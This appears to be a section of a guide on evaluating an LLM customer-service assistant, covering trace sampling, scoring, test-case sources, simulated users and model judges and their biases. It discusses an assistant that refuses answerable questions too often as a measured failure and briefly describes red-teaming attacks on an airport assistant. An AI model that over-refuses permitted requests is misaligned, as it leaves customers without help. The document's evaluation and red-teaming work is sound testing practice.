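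The same method is almost useless for finding the supplier's worst failure. If the assistant misses five emergencies in 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 100 traces has about a 0.5% chance of including one. The reader could stop learning anything from new traces without ever having seen a missed emergency. Drawing the 100 traces only from the 500 conversations a month with medically dependent customers in a power cut would raise the chance to well over half, but the team would have to suspect the failure first to know where to look. By the time the team found an example, the assistant would also have already put a customer in danger.

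The practitioner who uses STPA also says that when evaluators report a problem near the end of development, teams usually go live and deal with it later.

Part of the dispute is about how much work a test takes. Husain and Shankar's warning applies mainly to tests that take a lot of work, and hamel.dev advises labelling 100 to 200 examples for each failure that a model judge is to detect. Doing that makes little sense for a failure that may never occur. A code check that the emergency number appears in a reply takes very little work, and it fits their exception for known constraints. The two sides still differ over failures that are severe, unseen and hard for code to recognise, such as missing a customer's indirect mention of a child's breathing machine. The supplier should build the test for that failure in advance.

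OpenAI combines the two approaches. Experts first define good results for each step of the workflow, and the team then reads 50 to 100 outputs from an early version to find out how it fails. The supplier could do the same and use what it finds to change how it tests for a missed emergency, for example by adding new ways to mention a ventilator, but it shouldn't weaken the requirement that the customer gets the number.

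### Pass or fail, or a rating

Hamel.dev recommends marking each check as pass or fail instead of rating it from 1 to 5. Reviewers disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and they choose the middle when they are unsure. A pass-or-fail mark forces them to decide. An average rating can also hide serious failures. A version that gets a 4 in all 100 conversations averages 4.0, while a version that gets a 5 in 80 conversations and a 1 in the other 20 averages 4.2, even though it failed 20 customers badly.

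Hamel.dev also argues that ratings need larger samples than pass/fail judgments to detect a difference, but this depends on how reliable the ratings are. Converting a rating to a pass or fail discards information. If ratings are consistent and normally distributed, 100 cases judged pass or fail, with the pass mark in the middle, are about as informative as 64 rated cases. Ratings lose this advantage when reviewers use the scale differently, which may well happen with qualities such as tone.

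A single pass-or-fail mark can also hide progress. One example from Anthropic is a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund. Anthropic recommends giving this agent partial credit, because it did better than one that fails at the first step. Several small pass-or-fail checks can provide partial credit. For example, the supplier can replace a 1-to-5 rating of an explanation with separate checks for the amount, the dates, the number of instalments, what the plan excludes and what happens after a missed payment. If the explanation passes four of the five checks, the supplier can also see which fact was missing.

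### Combining the checks

To summarise many checks in a single number, Hamel.dev suggests the "pass all" rate, the share of cases that pass every check. It is strict and easy to explain, but it depends on how the failures overlap. If five checks each pass 95% of cases, the pass-all rate is 95% when the same cases fail every check, 77% when the failures are independent and 75% when no case fails more than one. Adding a check can lower the rate but never raise it, so rates from before and after the change may not be comparable.

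A weighted composite gives some checks more influence than others. Suppose the supplier tests two versions on payment plans:

| Check | Weight | Version A passes | Version B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The announced plan exists | 40% | 100% | 97% |
| The customer agreed first | 30% | 98% | 98% |
| The explanation is complete | 20% | 85% | 97% |
| The tone is appropriate | 10% | 80% | 95% |
| **Weighted score** | | **94.4%** | **97.1%** |

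Version B has the higher composite score even though it announces a plan that doesn't exist in 3% of cases, because its better manners and fuller explanations make up for those failures. Combining harms into a single total could likewise let convenience offset danger. Hamel.dev discourages complicated composite scores for a different reason. When one rises from 3.2 to 3.7, people are pleased but don't know what has improved for users.

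Composites can still help a team decide what to work on next. In its example of checking expense receipts, OpenAI's *Eval-Driven System Design* relates test results to their financial effect so that the team doesn't spend time on improvements worth little.

For a release, the supplier needs the separate results and two pass-all rates. One rate covers the checks that can block a release, here the first two, and the other covers checks for failures that the supplier can tolerate for a while. hamel.dev also suggests this grouping. Version B would fail the blocking checks whatever its tone. Version A would also need attention, because in 2% of cases it created a plan before the customer had agreed.

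### Refusing too often and too rarely

Some measures are misleading unless the team reports them in pairs. If the supplier tests only whether the assistant declines questions it can't answer, an assistant that declines everything gets full marks. Anthropic had a similar problem with web search in Claude, which had to search for the weather but not for who founded Apple. Anthropic tested both kinds of question and needed many rounds of changes to get the balance right.

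Hamel.dev recommends roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones should tempt the model to invent something, for example by including a false premise or asking about a fact missing from the documents. Suppose the supplier tries 100 of each on a cautious version and a bold one:

| | Cautious version | Bold version |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions declined, out of 100 | 98 | 70 |
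| Answerable questions declined, out of 100 | 30 | 2 |
| Correct decisions, out of 200 | 168 | 168 |

Both versions decide correctly 84% of the time, but customers would have very different experiences. If 950 of every 1,000 live questions are answerable, the cautious version would invent one answer and turn away 285 customers it could have helped. The bold version would invent 15 answers and turn away 19 such customers. Which is better depends on how much harm an invented answer would do.

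The supplier therefore needs a pass mark for each rate, and probably different ones for different workflows. It should also check the answers, because an assistant that rightly decides to answer can still be wrong. Refusals can also be good or bad. In a good one, the assistant might say, "I can't see when your power will be back, but if anyone at home relies on medical equipment, call this number now," which declines the question but still gives the customer what they need.

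## Building the test cases

The electricity supplier has its measures and pass marks, and now needs good test conversations to apply them to. In the Singapore pilot, 13 of the 17 participants told AI Verify Foundation that finding or generating test data was a challenge, and no other difficulty affected more than five.

The supplier can draw on seven sources:

| Source | What it can show | How it misleads |
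|---|---|---|
| Production traces | What customers ask, in their own words | Customers who avoid the chat are missing |
| Expert-written cases | Whether the assistant copes with situations that specialists know to be dangerous | Experts write clearer, fuller messages than customers do |
| Past work, replayed from its original state | Whether the new version would have handled a real job | The customer's old replies may not fit the new version's questions |
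| Adapted public datasets | Whether basic skills are in place, quickly and cheaply | The tasks and labels suit somebody else's product |
| Synthetic cases | Whether rare combinations work | The messages are too tidy, and the team chose the mix |
| Adversarial probing | What a determined person can make the assistant do | The results give no idea how often anyone will try |
| Simulated users | How the assistant copes with a whole conversation | They are more patient and forthcoming than people |

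### Picking conversations to read

The supplier can read perhaps a few hundred of its 100,000 monthly conversations, so its way of picking them matters. hamel.dev compares several methods.

A random sample represents overall traffic fairly, but it probably won't include rare failures such as missed emergencies. The team can also use clustering software to group conversations with similar content, then read a few from each group. This might find the few customers who ask about solar panels. But the groups depend on what the software compares, so clustering by topic could put calm and desperate messages about the same bill together.

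The team can also sort chats by length, waiting time or number of tool calls, although a chat may be long only because the customer is talkative. A classifier can flag likely failures, but it is better at finding the kinds it already recognises. Complaints are a direct way to find unhappy customers, but they leave out everyone who doesn't complain.

Suppose the assistant gives people who are moving home the wrong closing date. The conversation is short and the customer says thank you, so sorting traces by length or complaints would never bring it up. This is why hamel.dev keeps some random traces in every batch. If 30 of each month's 100 traces are random, the supplier will have read 360 random traces after a year, and there is a 97% chance that at least one shows a failure affecting 1% of conversations.

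### What a recorded outcome is worth

A stored conversation usually comes with a record of how it ended, but GitHub warns against treating that record as the right answer. A developer may dismiss an alert about a leaked credential because the alert was false, or because they have replaced the credential, accepted the risk or want to get on with other work. In the last three cases, the alert was correct.

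Suppose 100 dismissed alerts include 60 false ones and 40 real ones. If the team labels all 100 as false, a perfect filter that hides the 60 and keeps the 40 will score 60%, while one that hides everything will score 100%.

The supplier's chat software has the same problem if it marks a conversation as "resolved" whether the customer clicked a button, a member of staff closed the window or ten minutes passed in silence. Records made by professionals need checking too. Changi General Hospital had historical patient records for its test, but people still had to annotate them before software could use them to score answers.

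Published answer keys can also be doubtful. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people play the customers in τ-bench, a public benchmark for customer service agents at an airline and an online shop. Of the conversations that failed the benchmark's automatic check, the participants judged 70.6% successful, and of those that passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either the check or the participants could be wrong, because the check accepts only one final state of the database and the participants may not have known the company's rules.

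### When experts disagree

For important cases, someone who knows the subject has to decide what a good result would be. Two people should label some of the same cases separately, so that their disagreements can show where the standard is vague.

Simple agreement is a poor guide when most cases pass. Jarmak gives an example that fits the supplier well. Two debt advisers mark 100 conversations. They both pass 85, both fail 5, and disagree on the other 10, with each failing 5 that the other passed. They agree 90% of the time. But each passes 90% of conversations, so if their marks were unrelated they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they have filled:

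kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Of the 15 conversations that at least one adviser marked as failing, both marked only five as failing. If both advisers passed everything, they would agree 100% of the time, but kappa would be undefined because the formula would divide by zero.

How to settle a disagreement depends on its cause. If one adviser overlooked a line in the trace, they correct their label. If the standard is unclear about, say, whether "I suppose so" counts as agreeing to a plan, the team rewrites the standard and both advisers mark the affected cases again. When experts understand the case equally well and still differ, hamel.dev recommends giving the final decision to one expert who understands the users, whom it calls the "benevolent dictator". This is quick and keeps the labels consistent, but they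 will also reflect that person's blind spots. The supplier could let its head of customer service decide on tone and a debt adviser decide what a customer can afford. If two answers are both defensible, the case shouldn't be able to block a release.

### Public datasets and attacks

Public datasets save work because they come with tasks and answers. They suit general risks best. The pilot's testers used them to test for risks such as toxic content and insecure code, but not to check answers drawn from a company's own documents. GitHub adapted outside examples to its task and reviewed the labels that didn't match its definition of a false alarm.

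The mix of tasks is harder to fix than the labels. For *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) collected 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used coding agents. In the longer sessions, the engineers moved between asking questions about the code, planning, reviewing and running things. Benchmarks built from lists of reported software issues cover a much narrower range. When the researchers split 700 benchmark tasks into several steps, the agent's cost roughly doubled, but the number of tasks it solved did not change consistently. The supplier could make the same mistake by testing only single questions, because a customer who asks why the bill went up may then ask for a payment plan.

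Adversarial probing, or red-teaming, means trying to make the product misbehave. One testing firm in the pilot used a tool to launch thousands of attacks on Changi Airport's assistant. Fourtitude's testers generated more attacks from a few starting prompts. A successful attack proves that the failure is possible, but the success rate is a poor measure of the risk. If 40 of 2,000 attacks on the electricity assistant work, an attacker's chance of success isn't 2%, because anyone who finds a working attack can reuse it.

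### Writing synthetic cases

hamel.dev recommends building synthetic cases in three stages. A model asked directly for "test questions for an electricity company" will produce a bland list full of near-repeats.

First, the team chooses dimensions, which are ways requests differ that might cause failures. The supplier picks user group (three values), workflow (four) and complication (five). For the complication, the customer may leave out an important fact, split the request over several messages, believe something untrue or reject the first offer, or a system the assistant needs may be down.

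The team next combines the dimensions, taking one value from each. hamel.dev suggests writing the first 20 combinations by hand, which forces the team to think about its users, and then having a model propose more. With few dimensions, software can list every combination and the team can remove the impossible ones. Here there are 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 combinations. Nobody makes an offer in a billing question or a power cut, so the team removes six and keeps 54. If many combinations were impossible, the team could ask the model to propose realistic ones directly, though the model would tend to miss rare ones.

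Only then does a model turn each combination into a message, using a separate prompt. Keeping the wording separate makes the messages less repetitive. Two messages for each combination give the supplier 108 cases, such as these:

| Group | Workflow | Complication | Opening message |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Moving home | Believes something untrue | "out on the 14th, new people just take over my account dont they" |
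| Other language | Billing question | Splits the request | In Polish, as three messages: "hello", "190 pounds", "why" |
| Vulnerable | Payment plan | Billing system is down | "can i do 40 a month til the 240s gone" |
| Vulnerable | Power cut | Leaves out an important fact | "how long til its back on, mums machine only does 4 hours" |

Results from synthetic cases can't show how common a failure is in live traffic. The team wanted to test outages, so the billing system or another system is down in 12 of the 54 combinations (22%). In live traffic, an outage might affect one in 500 conversations. If 11% of the synthetic cases fail, that figure mostly reflects the mix of cases the team chose.

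hamel.dev lists the areas where synthetic data is least reliable: specialised documents, less widely used languages and dialects, high-stakes fields such as medicine and emergency response, groups that appear rarely in a model's training data, and anything whose realism the team can't check. For the supplier this is awkward, because it has the fewest real conversations with just those customers. A model can imagine a message from somebody whose oxygen machine is running down at night, but the result may be far too calm and complete. Native speakers, carers and debt advisers should therefore rewrite these cases, and the team should compare them with real messages as soon as it has some.

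### The Singapore Airlines test

Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a large test set made mostly this way. Singapore Airlines' public website has an assistant that answers travel questions from selected company documents. The airline and its testers considered wrong or incomplete answers the main risk remaining after existing safeguards. For example, a traveller who gets the wrong entry requirements could lose money.

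The airline's business units had already written questions for internal tests. The airline gave these to Resaro, an outside testing firm, along with the correct answers and the documents that contained them. Resaro had a model write new questions and answers. It also altered the airline's questions by adding misspellings and swapping in synonyms. The final set had 2,800 questions, about two-thirds written by the model and one-third altered versions of the airline's own.

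For each question, a model split the assistant's answer and the correct answer into separate claims, such as "a visa is required" and "the passport must be valid for six months". A model judge checked which claims in the answer had support and which correct claims were missing. Resaro then ran component tests to measure whether the search found the right documents, whether it also returned irrelevant ones, and whether the answer stuck to the documents.

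Resaro published no scores, so the case shows how to build such a set but not how well the assistant performed. The set's great strength is that each question has a known answer and source, which lets the testers trace a wrong answer to its cause. But by Resaro's breakdown, none of the 2,800 questions is a passenger's message in its original wording, so a score of 95% would not mean that 95% of passengers get a correct answer. Resaro suggests improving the evaluation by giving important claims more weight, running each question several times and measuring how clear the answers are.

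The electricity supplier could use this method for billing questions, where the answer is in a document or an account. Requests for a payment plan are different because success depends on what the customer says next.

### Replaying past work

The supplier can get realistic conversations by giving the new version a job that somebody has already done. It restores a test account to the state it was in when the customer wrote, including the balance, the policy documents and any power cuts, and then sends the customer's original message.

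Software teams have the best evidence on how well this works, because they keep every past version of their code. In *Change2Task*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 1,130 accepted code changes, rebuilt the state before each change and asked agents to redo the work. They kept only the 900 tasks whose tests passed on the working code, failed after they undid the change and passed again when they restored it. Four agents solved 41.1% of tasks in both the original and rebuilt versions, and the results agreed on 89.7% of individual tasks.

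The supplier can borrow the pass-fail-pass check. A payment-plan case should fail if nobody does anything and pass if a staff member sets up the plan by hand. A case that passes in both situations is broken.

Unlike code, however, customers respond to what the assistant says, so their recorded replies may not fit a new assistant's questions. If the old assistant asked for an account number and the new one asks what the customer can afford, the recorded reply makes no sense. *REAP* (2026), which builds tests from the live use of a coding assistant and keeps the developers' exact words, avoids this problem by using only conversations with a single request. This excludes many conversations. In the sample collected by Slinko and colleagues, a third of sessions had at least three messages from the user.

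The alternative is to have a model play the customer. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) extract a profile from each real session, covering what the person wanted, their requirements and preferences, how they wrote and when they would stop. They warn that if the original agent did badly, the profile may describe an irritable person, and the simulated user will then keep complaining even when the new agent does everything right.

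### How simulated users compare with real ones

A simulated user receives a goal and some facts, reads each reply and writes the next message. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (September 2025) described direct comparisons between simulated users and real people as scarce. Several have appeared since, and most find that simulated customers are too easy to serve.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people and 31 simulators talk to the same agent about the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and more often with most of the general-purpose models used as simulators, up to 77.8%. Very short messages made up 29.0% of what people wrote but only 1.0% of what GPT-4o wrote, and GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) found similar differences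 using about 1,000 real chats on other subjects. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while six prompted simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulators also gave more praise and revealed more about themselves.

One remedy is to train a model on real users' messages, but results so far are mixed. One such model, UserLM, was the closest to real users overall in Liu and colleagues' comparison, though some of the chats came from a collection used to train it. In the customer-service tasks, it was among the worst and sometimes introduced itself as the agent. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Yue and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which trained simulators lowered assistants' scores and so exposed hidden weaknesses. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also saw lower scores with trained simulators, but attributed them to the simulators' trouble following detailed instructions.

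Most comparisons can't test whether simulated customers give up realistically, because the people paid to play customers have no reason to give up. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service. Chen gave a model each conversation up to a certain point and asked it for the customer's next message. For customers who eventually paid, the simulated messages were about as close to a purchase as the real ones. Customers who never paid resisted in 25.1% of their real messages, but in only 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the model that it could lose interest didn't solve this, because it then became too reluctant when playing buyers. If the electricity supplier wants to test a customer who drops out halfway through arranging a payment plan, it should write that into the case ("leaves if asked for the account number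 a third time") rather than rely on the model to drop out unprompted.

Some groups of users are harder to simulate than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) chose 18 τ-bench tasks on which an agent had averaged a 50% success rate with a simulated user. With real users in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, but the gaps were much larger at some levels of difficulty. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Part of the first gap may be luck, since an agent that fails a task five times in a row can still succeed on the sixth. The average gap across difficulty levels was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American English. Changing only the model that played the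 user also moved the agent's score on a larger set of tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

A simulated user that sounds more human can be a less accurate guide to how often an agent succeeds with real users. In *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026), the agent succeeded with 61% of real users. Giving Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite an invented personality when it played the user helped it pass for human, but widened the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and real users from 21 to 34 percentage points. The paper's own method reduced the gap to 12 points.

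Checks on simulators can miss serious faults as well. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues gave simulated users ten faults, for example by telling them to approve broken work or to favour one agent. Four existing sets of measures detected at most six of the ten, and some overall scores rose when the simulated user accepted broken work. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but the researchers had also designed the faults. Among the six simulators they compared, the one whose rankings of agents best matched those of real users was not the one that behaved most like real users.

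Simulated users are still useful for comparing many versions because they are fast and repeatable. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every area, and reporting whether the versions rank in the same order. The supplier could run all its payment-plan cases with a simulator and pay 40 people, some with experience of debt, to try a selection on invented accounts. If version A beats version B only with the simulator, the supplier shouldn't conclude that A is better.

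### The supplier's 600 cases

The supplier decides it can produce 600 cases for judging a release. Most testers in the pilot managed with a few hundred, and many of those projects took 50 to 100 hours in total. At 20 minutes each, 600 cases would take 200 hours to write. The supplier now has to divide the cases among its three user groups.

| Group | Conversations a month | Cases in proportion to use | Cases divided equally | Conversations each case represents, if divided equally |
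|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80,000 | 480 | 200 | 400 |
| Other languages | 15,000 | 90 | 200 | 75 |
| Vulnerable | 5,000 | 30 | 200 | 25 |

Sampling in proportion to use is simple, and the plain average estimates the result for all traffic. But the sample would include only 30 vulnerable customers, too few to say much about that group, as a later section explains. Only about three of them would be medically dependent customers in a power cut, whereas sampling equal numbers would give about 20.

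Jarmak shows that a single miss can change the detection rate sharply when a sample contains few defects. If 2% of items are defective, a proportional sample of 100 contains two defects, and missing one cuts the detection rate from 100% to 50%. In a sample with 40 defects, one miss changes the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

The supplier therefore chooses 200 cases per group and corrects the average by reweighting. Suppose 8 English cases fail, along with 24 in other languages and 20 with vulnerable customers. That is 52 failures out of 600, or 8.7%. Weighting each failure by the number of conversations it represents gives a monthly estimate of

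8 × 400 + 24 × 75 + 20 × 25 = 5,500 failed conversations, or 5.5%

This works only if each group's 200 cases resemble that group's real traffic. If the team filled the English group with attacks and system failures, each failure would still count as 400 conversations, and the estimate would be far too high. The supplier should draw all 600 cases from recent conversations, choosing at random within each group, and rewrite them with invented accounts. The 108 synthetic cases, the experts' emergencies, the replays of known failures and the attacks go into a separate challenge set. The team reports those results as counts and leaves them out of the average, but a failure in the challenge set can still block a release.

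### Keeping the cases secret and the records straight

The people who improve the assistant shouldn't see the 600 cases, because they would gradually fit the assistant to them, even without meaning to. They can work with the traces from their error analysis and half of the challenge set instead.

Cases can leak in less obvious ways. Someone may copy a good test conversation into the system prompt as an example, or save the correct answers in a folder that the assistant searches. A supplier that trains its own model on old chats may include the chats its test cases came from. Altered versions of one question, like those in the Singapore Airlines set, must all stay on the same side of the split between development and test cases, because a team that has fixed a failure on the misspelt version has practically seen the original. Public tasks may already be in a model's training data. Seshadri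 and colleagues used the older GPT-4o as their agent partly because it came out before τ-bench, and *REAP* keeps collecting new tasks so that they are more recent than the models it tests.

Once the developers have read a held-back case to find out why it failed, it is no longer unseen, so the supplier can give it to them for everyday testing and draw a new one. But replacing failed cases with fresh random ones raises the score even if the assistant hasn't changed, so the team must run the old version of the assistant on the new set before comparing it with the new version.

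GitHub records the prompt, model, dataset version and system configuration for every run. For each case, the supplier should also record where it came from, who labelled it, which version of the standard they used, and what has changed since. If a model plays the customer, the supplier should record its version and instructions too. Suppose 546 of the 600 cases pass, or 91%, and the team then finds that 20 of the failed cases were broken and deletes them. The raw pass rate rises to 546 out of 580, or 94%. Without a record of the deletion, anyone who later looks at the chart will think the assistant improved.

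## Scoring answers with code, experts and model judges

The electricity supplier needs code, experts and a model judge to decide whether its assistant passes the test cases for the payment-plan workflow. The supplier should use code wherever a fixed rule can settle the question and experts where no rule can. It should use a model judge when questions of judgement come up too often for experts to answer them all.

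### Which scorer for which question

Code can check that the plan exists. In an example from hamel.dev, the tester asks an assistant to add a contact, then queries the database for exactly one record with the requested details. The supplier's check should also require exactly one £240 plan, because a retry after a timeout can leave a customer with two. This needs no expert labels, only a few accounts that should pass and a few that should fail (no plan, two plans, the wrong amount) to test the check itself.

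Code can score quite complicated tasks. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel et al.) describes the checker for Gaia2, a benchmark for agents. The checker uses no language model. It compares an agent's actions, their order and their timing with a sequence that people have marked as correct. On 450 hand-labelled runs, its precision was 0.99 and its recall 0.95.

An expert decides whether the plan suits the customer. If the customer writes, "40 should be ok if they dont cut my hours again", a rule that checks for agreement would pass this, but a debt adviser would notice that the customer may well miss a payment. For customers writing in another language, hamel.dev recommends a reviewer who knows both the language and the culture, because a translation can keep the literal meaning of a reply and lose its tone.

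A model judge can assess whether the assistant explained that the plan doesn't cover current bills. The assistant can say this in too many ways for a list of phrases to work, and the supplier wants to check hundreds of conversations for every new version. The supplier should build the judge only if explanations still fail after it corrects the system prompt, because judges need weekly maintenance as well as expert labels, according to hamel.dev.

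### Building a judge

Each judge should look for one failure and return pass or fail. In *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, Ziyou Yan (2025) warns against the "God Evaluator", a single prompt that scores five to ten qualities at once. Yan has never seen one work well, and when its scores are wrong, it is hard to tell which quality is responsible.

The supplier's prompt might define the failure as "the assistant sets up a plan without telling the customer that new bills must still be paid". Writing such a definition takes some care. *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge-building tool that more than 700 people at IBM had used. Some users wrote criteria that fitted only one example, while others wrote criteria so vague that the model had to infer what they meant.

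The judge should see only what it needs, which here is the conversation and the stored plan. Extra context can make a judge worse, according to hamel.dev, which suggests removing one piece at a time to see whether the judge's agreement with the expert changes.

The expert labels 100 to 200 conversations for this one failure, and the team splits them into three sets:

- **Examples** (10% to 20% of the labels) can go into the judge's prompt.
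- **The tuning set** (40% to 45%) shows the team where the judge and the expert disagree, so that it can improve the prompt.
- **The final test set** (40% to 45%) stays untouched until the team has stopped changing the judge.

The final test set stays hidden, like the supplier's 600 release cases, because results on conversations used for tuning overstate performance. The expert's standard often shifts in the meantime, and the affected conversations then need new labels.

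hamel.dev advises having 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 failures in both the tuning set and the final test set. That means at least 120 conversations in those two sets, so 100 labels won't be enough and about 135 is the practical minimum. With 200 labels, the supplier could use 30 as examples, 85 for tuning and 85 for the final test.

Finding the failures can take longer than labelling them. If 5% of explanations omit current bills, an expert would have to read about 1,200 conversations to find 60 with that omission. Yan gets more failures by running a weaker model on the same inputs. Its mistakes resemble those of a live product, whereas a strong model asked to write bad answers tends to make mistakes that are too obvious or too subtle.

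The finished judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures it catches, and its specificity is the share of good answers it passes. Suppose the final test set contains 40 failures and 40 good answers. If the judge flags 32 of the failures and passes 38 of the good answers, its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.95. Some papers reverse the terms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines sensitivity as the share of correct answers the judge accepts, so anyone using the paper's software to estimate a failure rate needs to swap the two rates.

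If either rate is too low, the team should read some of the disagreements before letting software rewrite the prompt. The judge may lack information it needs, or the expert's label may be wrong, and rewording the prompt would fix neither problem.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose the judge flags 12% of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations. Some of those flags are false alarms, and some failures have no flag, so 12% is not the failure rate. The flagged rate combines the failures that the judge caught with the good answers that it wrongly flagged:

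flagged rate = true failure rate × sensitivity + (1 − true failure rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true failure rate gives

flagged rate = true failure rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for it gives

true failure rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the supplier, this is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.75, or 9.3%. If about 93 of the 1,000 conversations failed, the judge would catch 75 of them and wrongly flag 45 of the other 907, which adds up to the 120 it flagged.

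Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Without it, the supplier's flagged rate would be higher than the true failure rate when the true rate is below 20%, and lower when it is above. The flagged rate also understates differences between versions, so if the true failure rate falls by four percentage points, the flagged rate falls by only three.

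The 9.3% estimate is much less certain than it looks, because all three inputs come from samples. If the team treats the sensitivity and specificity as exact, the 95% interval (a later section explains these) runs from 6.6% to 12.0%. Lee and colleagues' method also accounts for the uncertainty in both of those rates. With only 40 failures and 40 good answers in the final test set, it gives an interval from 0% to 17%.

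Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, because the great majority of conversations are good and a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate applies to all of them. If the expert labelled 400 good answers and the judge passed 380, the interval would narrow to 5.5% to 13.8%. An even split between passes and failures is useful for tuning a judge but uses labels inefficiently when correcting its results. In this example, about five good answers for every failure would give the narrowest interval for the same number of labels.

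A team can also use resampling to show how uncertain a corrected figure is. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. The judge had correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs. The researchers redrew the sample of papers and both error rates 10,000 times, recalculating the corrected figure each time.

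### When the correction breaks down

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1. If the two rates add up to 1, the judge flags good and bad answers equally often, so its flags contain no information. If they add up to 1.1, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes an error of ten points in the result.

Rare failures are hard to measure even with a decent judge. If the supplier's judge flagged only 4% of conversations, the formula would give an impossible failure rate of −1.3%, which suggests that this judge can't measure a failure that rare.

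It is dangerous to measure a judge's error rates on one version of a product and apply them to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with biology questions that had known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with an uncertainty interval far from zero.

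The correction made things worse because the judge was much poorer at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident wrong answer, but the interval then ran from about −64 to +53 points. This case was unusually bad, and the same judge did better on mathematics. Still, a supplier comparing a version that writes short explanations with one that writes long ones should measure the judge's error rates on both versions, and separately for each user group.

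Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts with the failure rate that experts found in a labelled sample and adjusts it if the judge flags a larger or smaller share of the unlabelled conversations than of the labelled ones. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, this gives more precise estimates than the correction formula. However, Lee and colleagues point out that it becomes biased if the labelled sample has a different failure rate from the rest, as it would if the team had sought out failures. The supplier could use this method when the labelled conversations are chosen at random and keep the correction formula for a set with extra failures.

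### How judges go wrong

Model judges often favour their own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the judges the models' names barely changed the bias, so hiding names does little to prevent it.

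Comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer avoids a problem in some earlier work. A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, as *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but the other judges also ranked its answers first overall. The study doesn't show which judges agreed most closely with doctors, because the doctors' review was incomplete.

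Pass-or-fail criteria reduce the bias but don't remove it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 judges whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were right. The ratio was below 2 for nine of the 12 judges. On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. Communication and emergency referrals, both of which matter to the electricity supplier, were among the topics most affected. A majority vote of judges from five model families reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

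Some model judges are biased against their own output. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three showed no clear bias either way. In the clinical-note test by Dejl and Pearson, the Qwen judge ranked its own notes first of six, while the Llama judge ranked its own last.

hamel.dev considers it usually fine to use the same model for the product and the judge, provided that the judge agrees with human labels on a narrow task. That seems right for tracking one product over time. It is riskier when the supplier compares two versions that run different models and the judge shares a model with one of them. The labels for both versions would reveal any favouritism, or the supplier could pick a judge from a third family.

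The evidence on length bias is mixed. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, though longer answers may also have been more complete. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of 12 judges, the judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of cases and people did in 60.2%. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), some models preferred padded answers while Claude preferred shorter ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges, but it used only one benchmark and one measure. The supplier can add two sentences that contain no information to 20 bad explanations and see whether any of them now pass.

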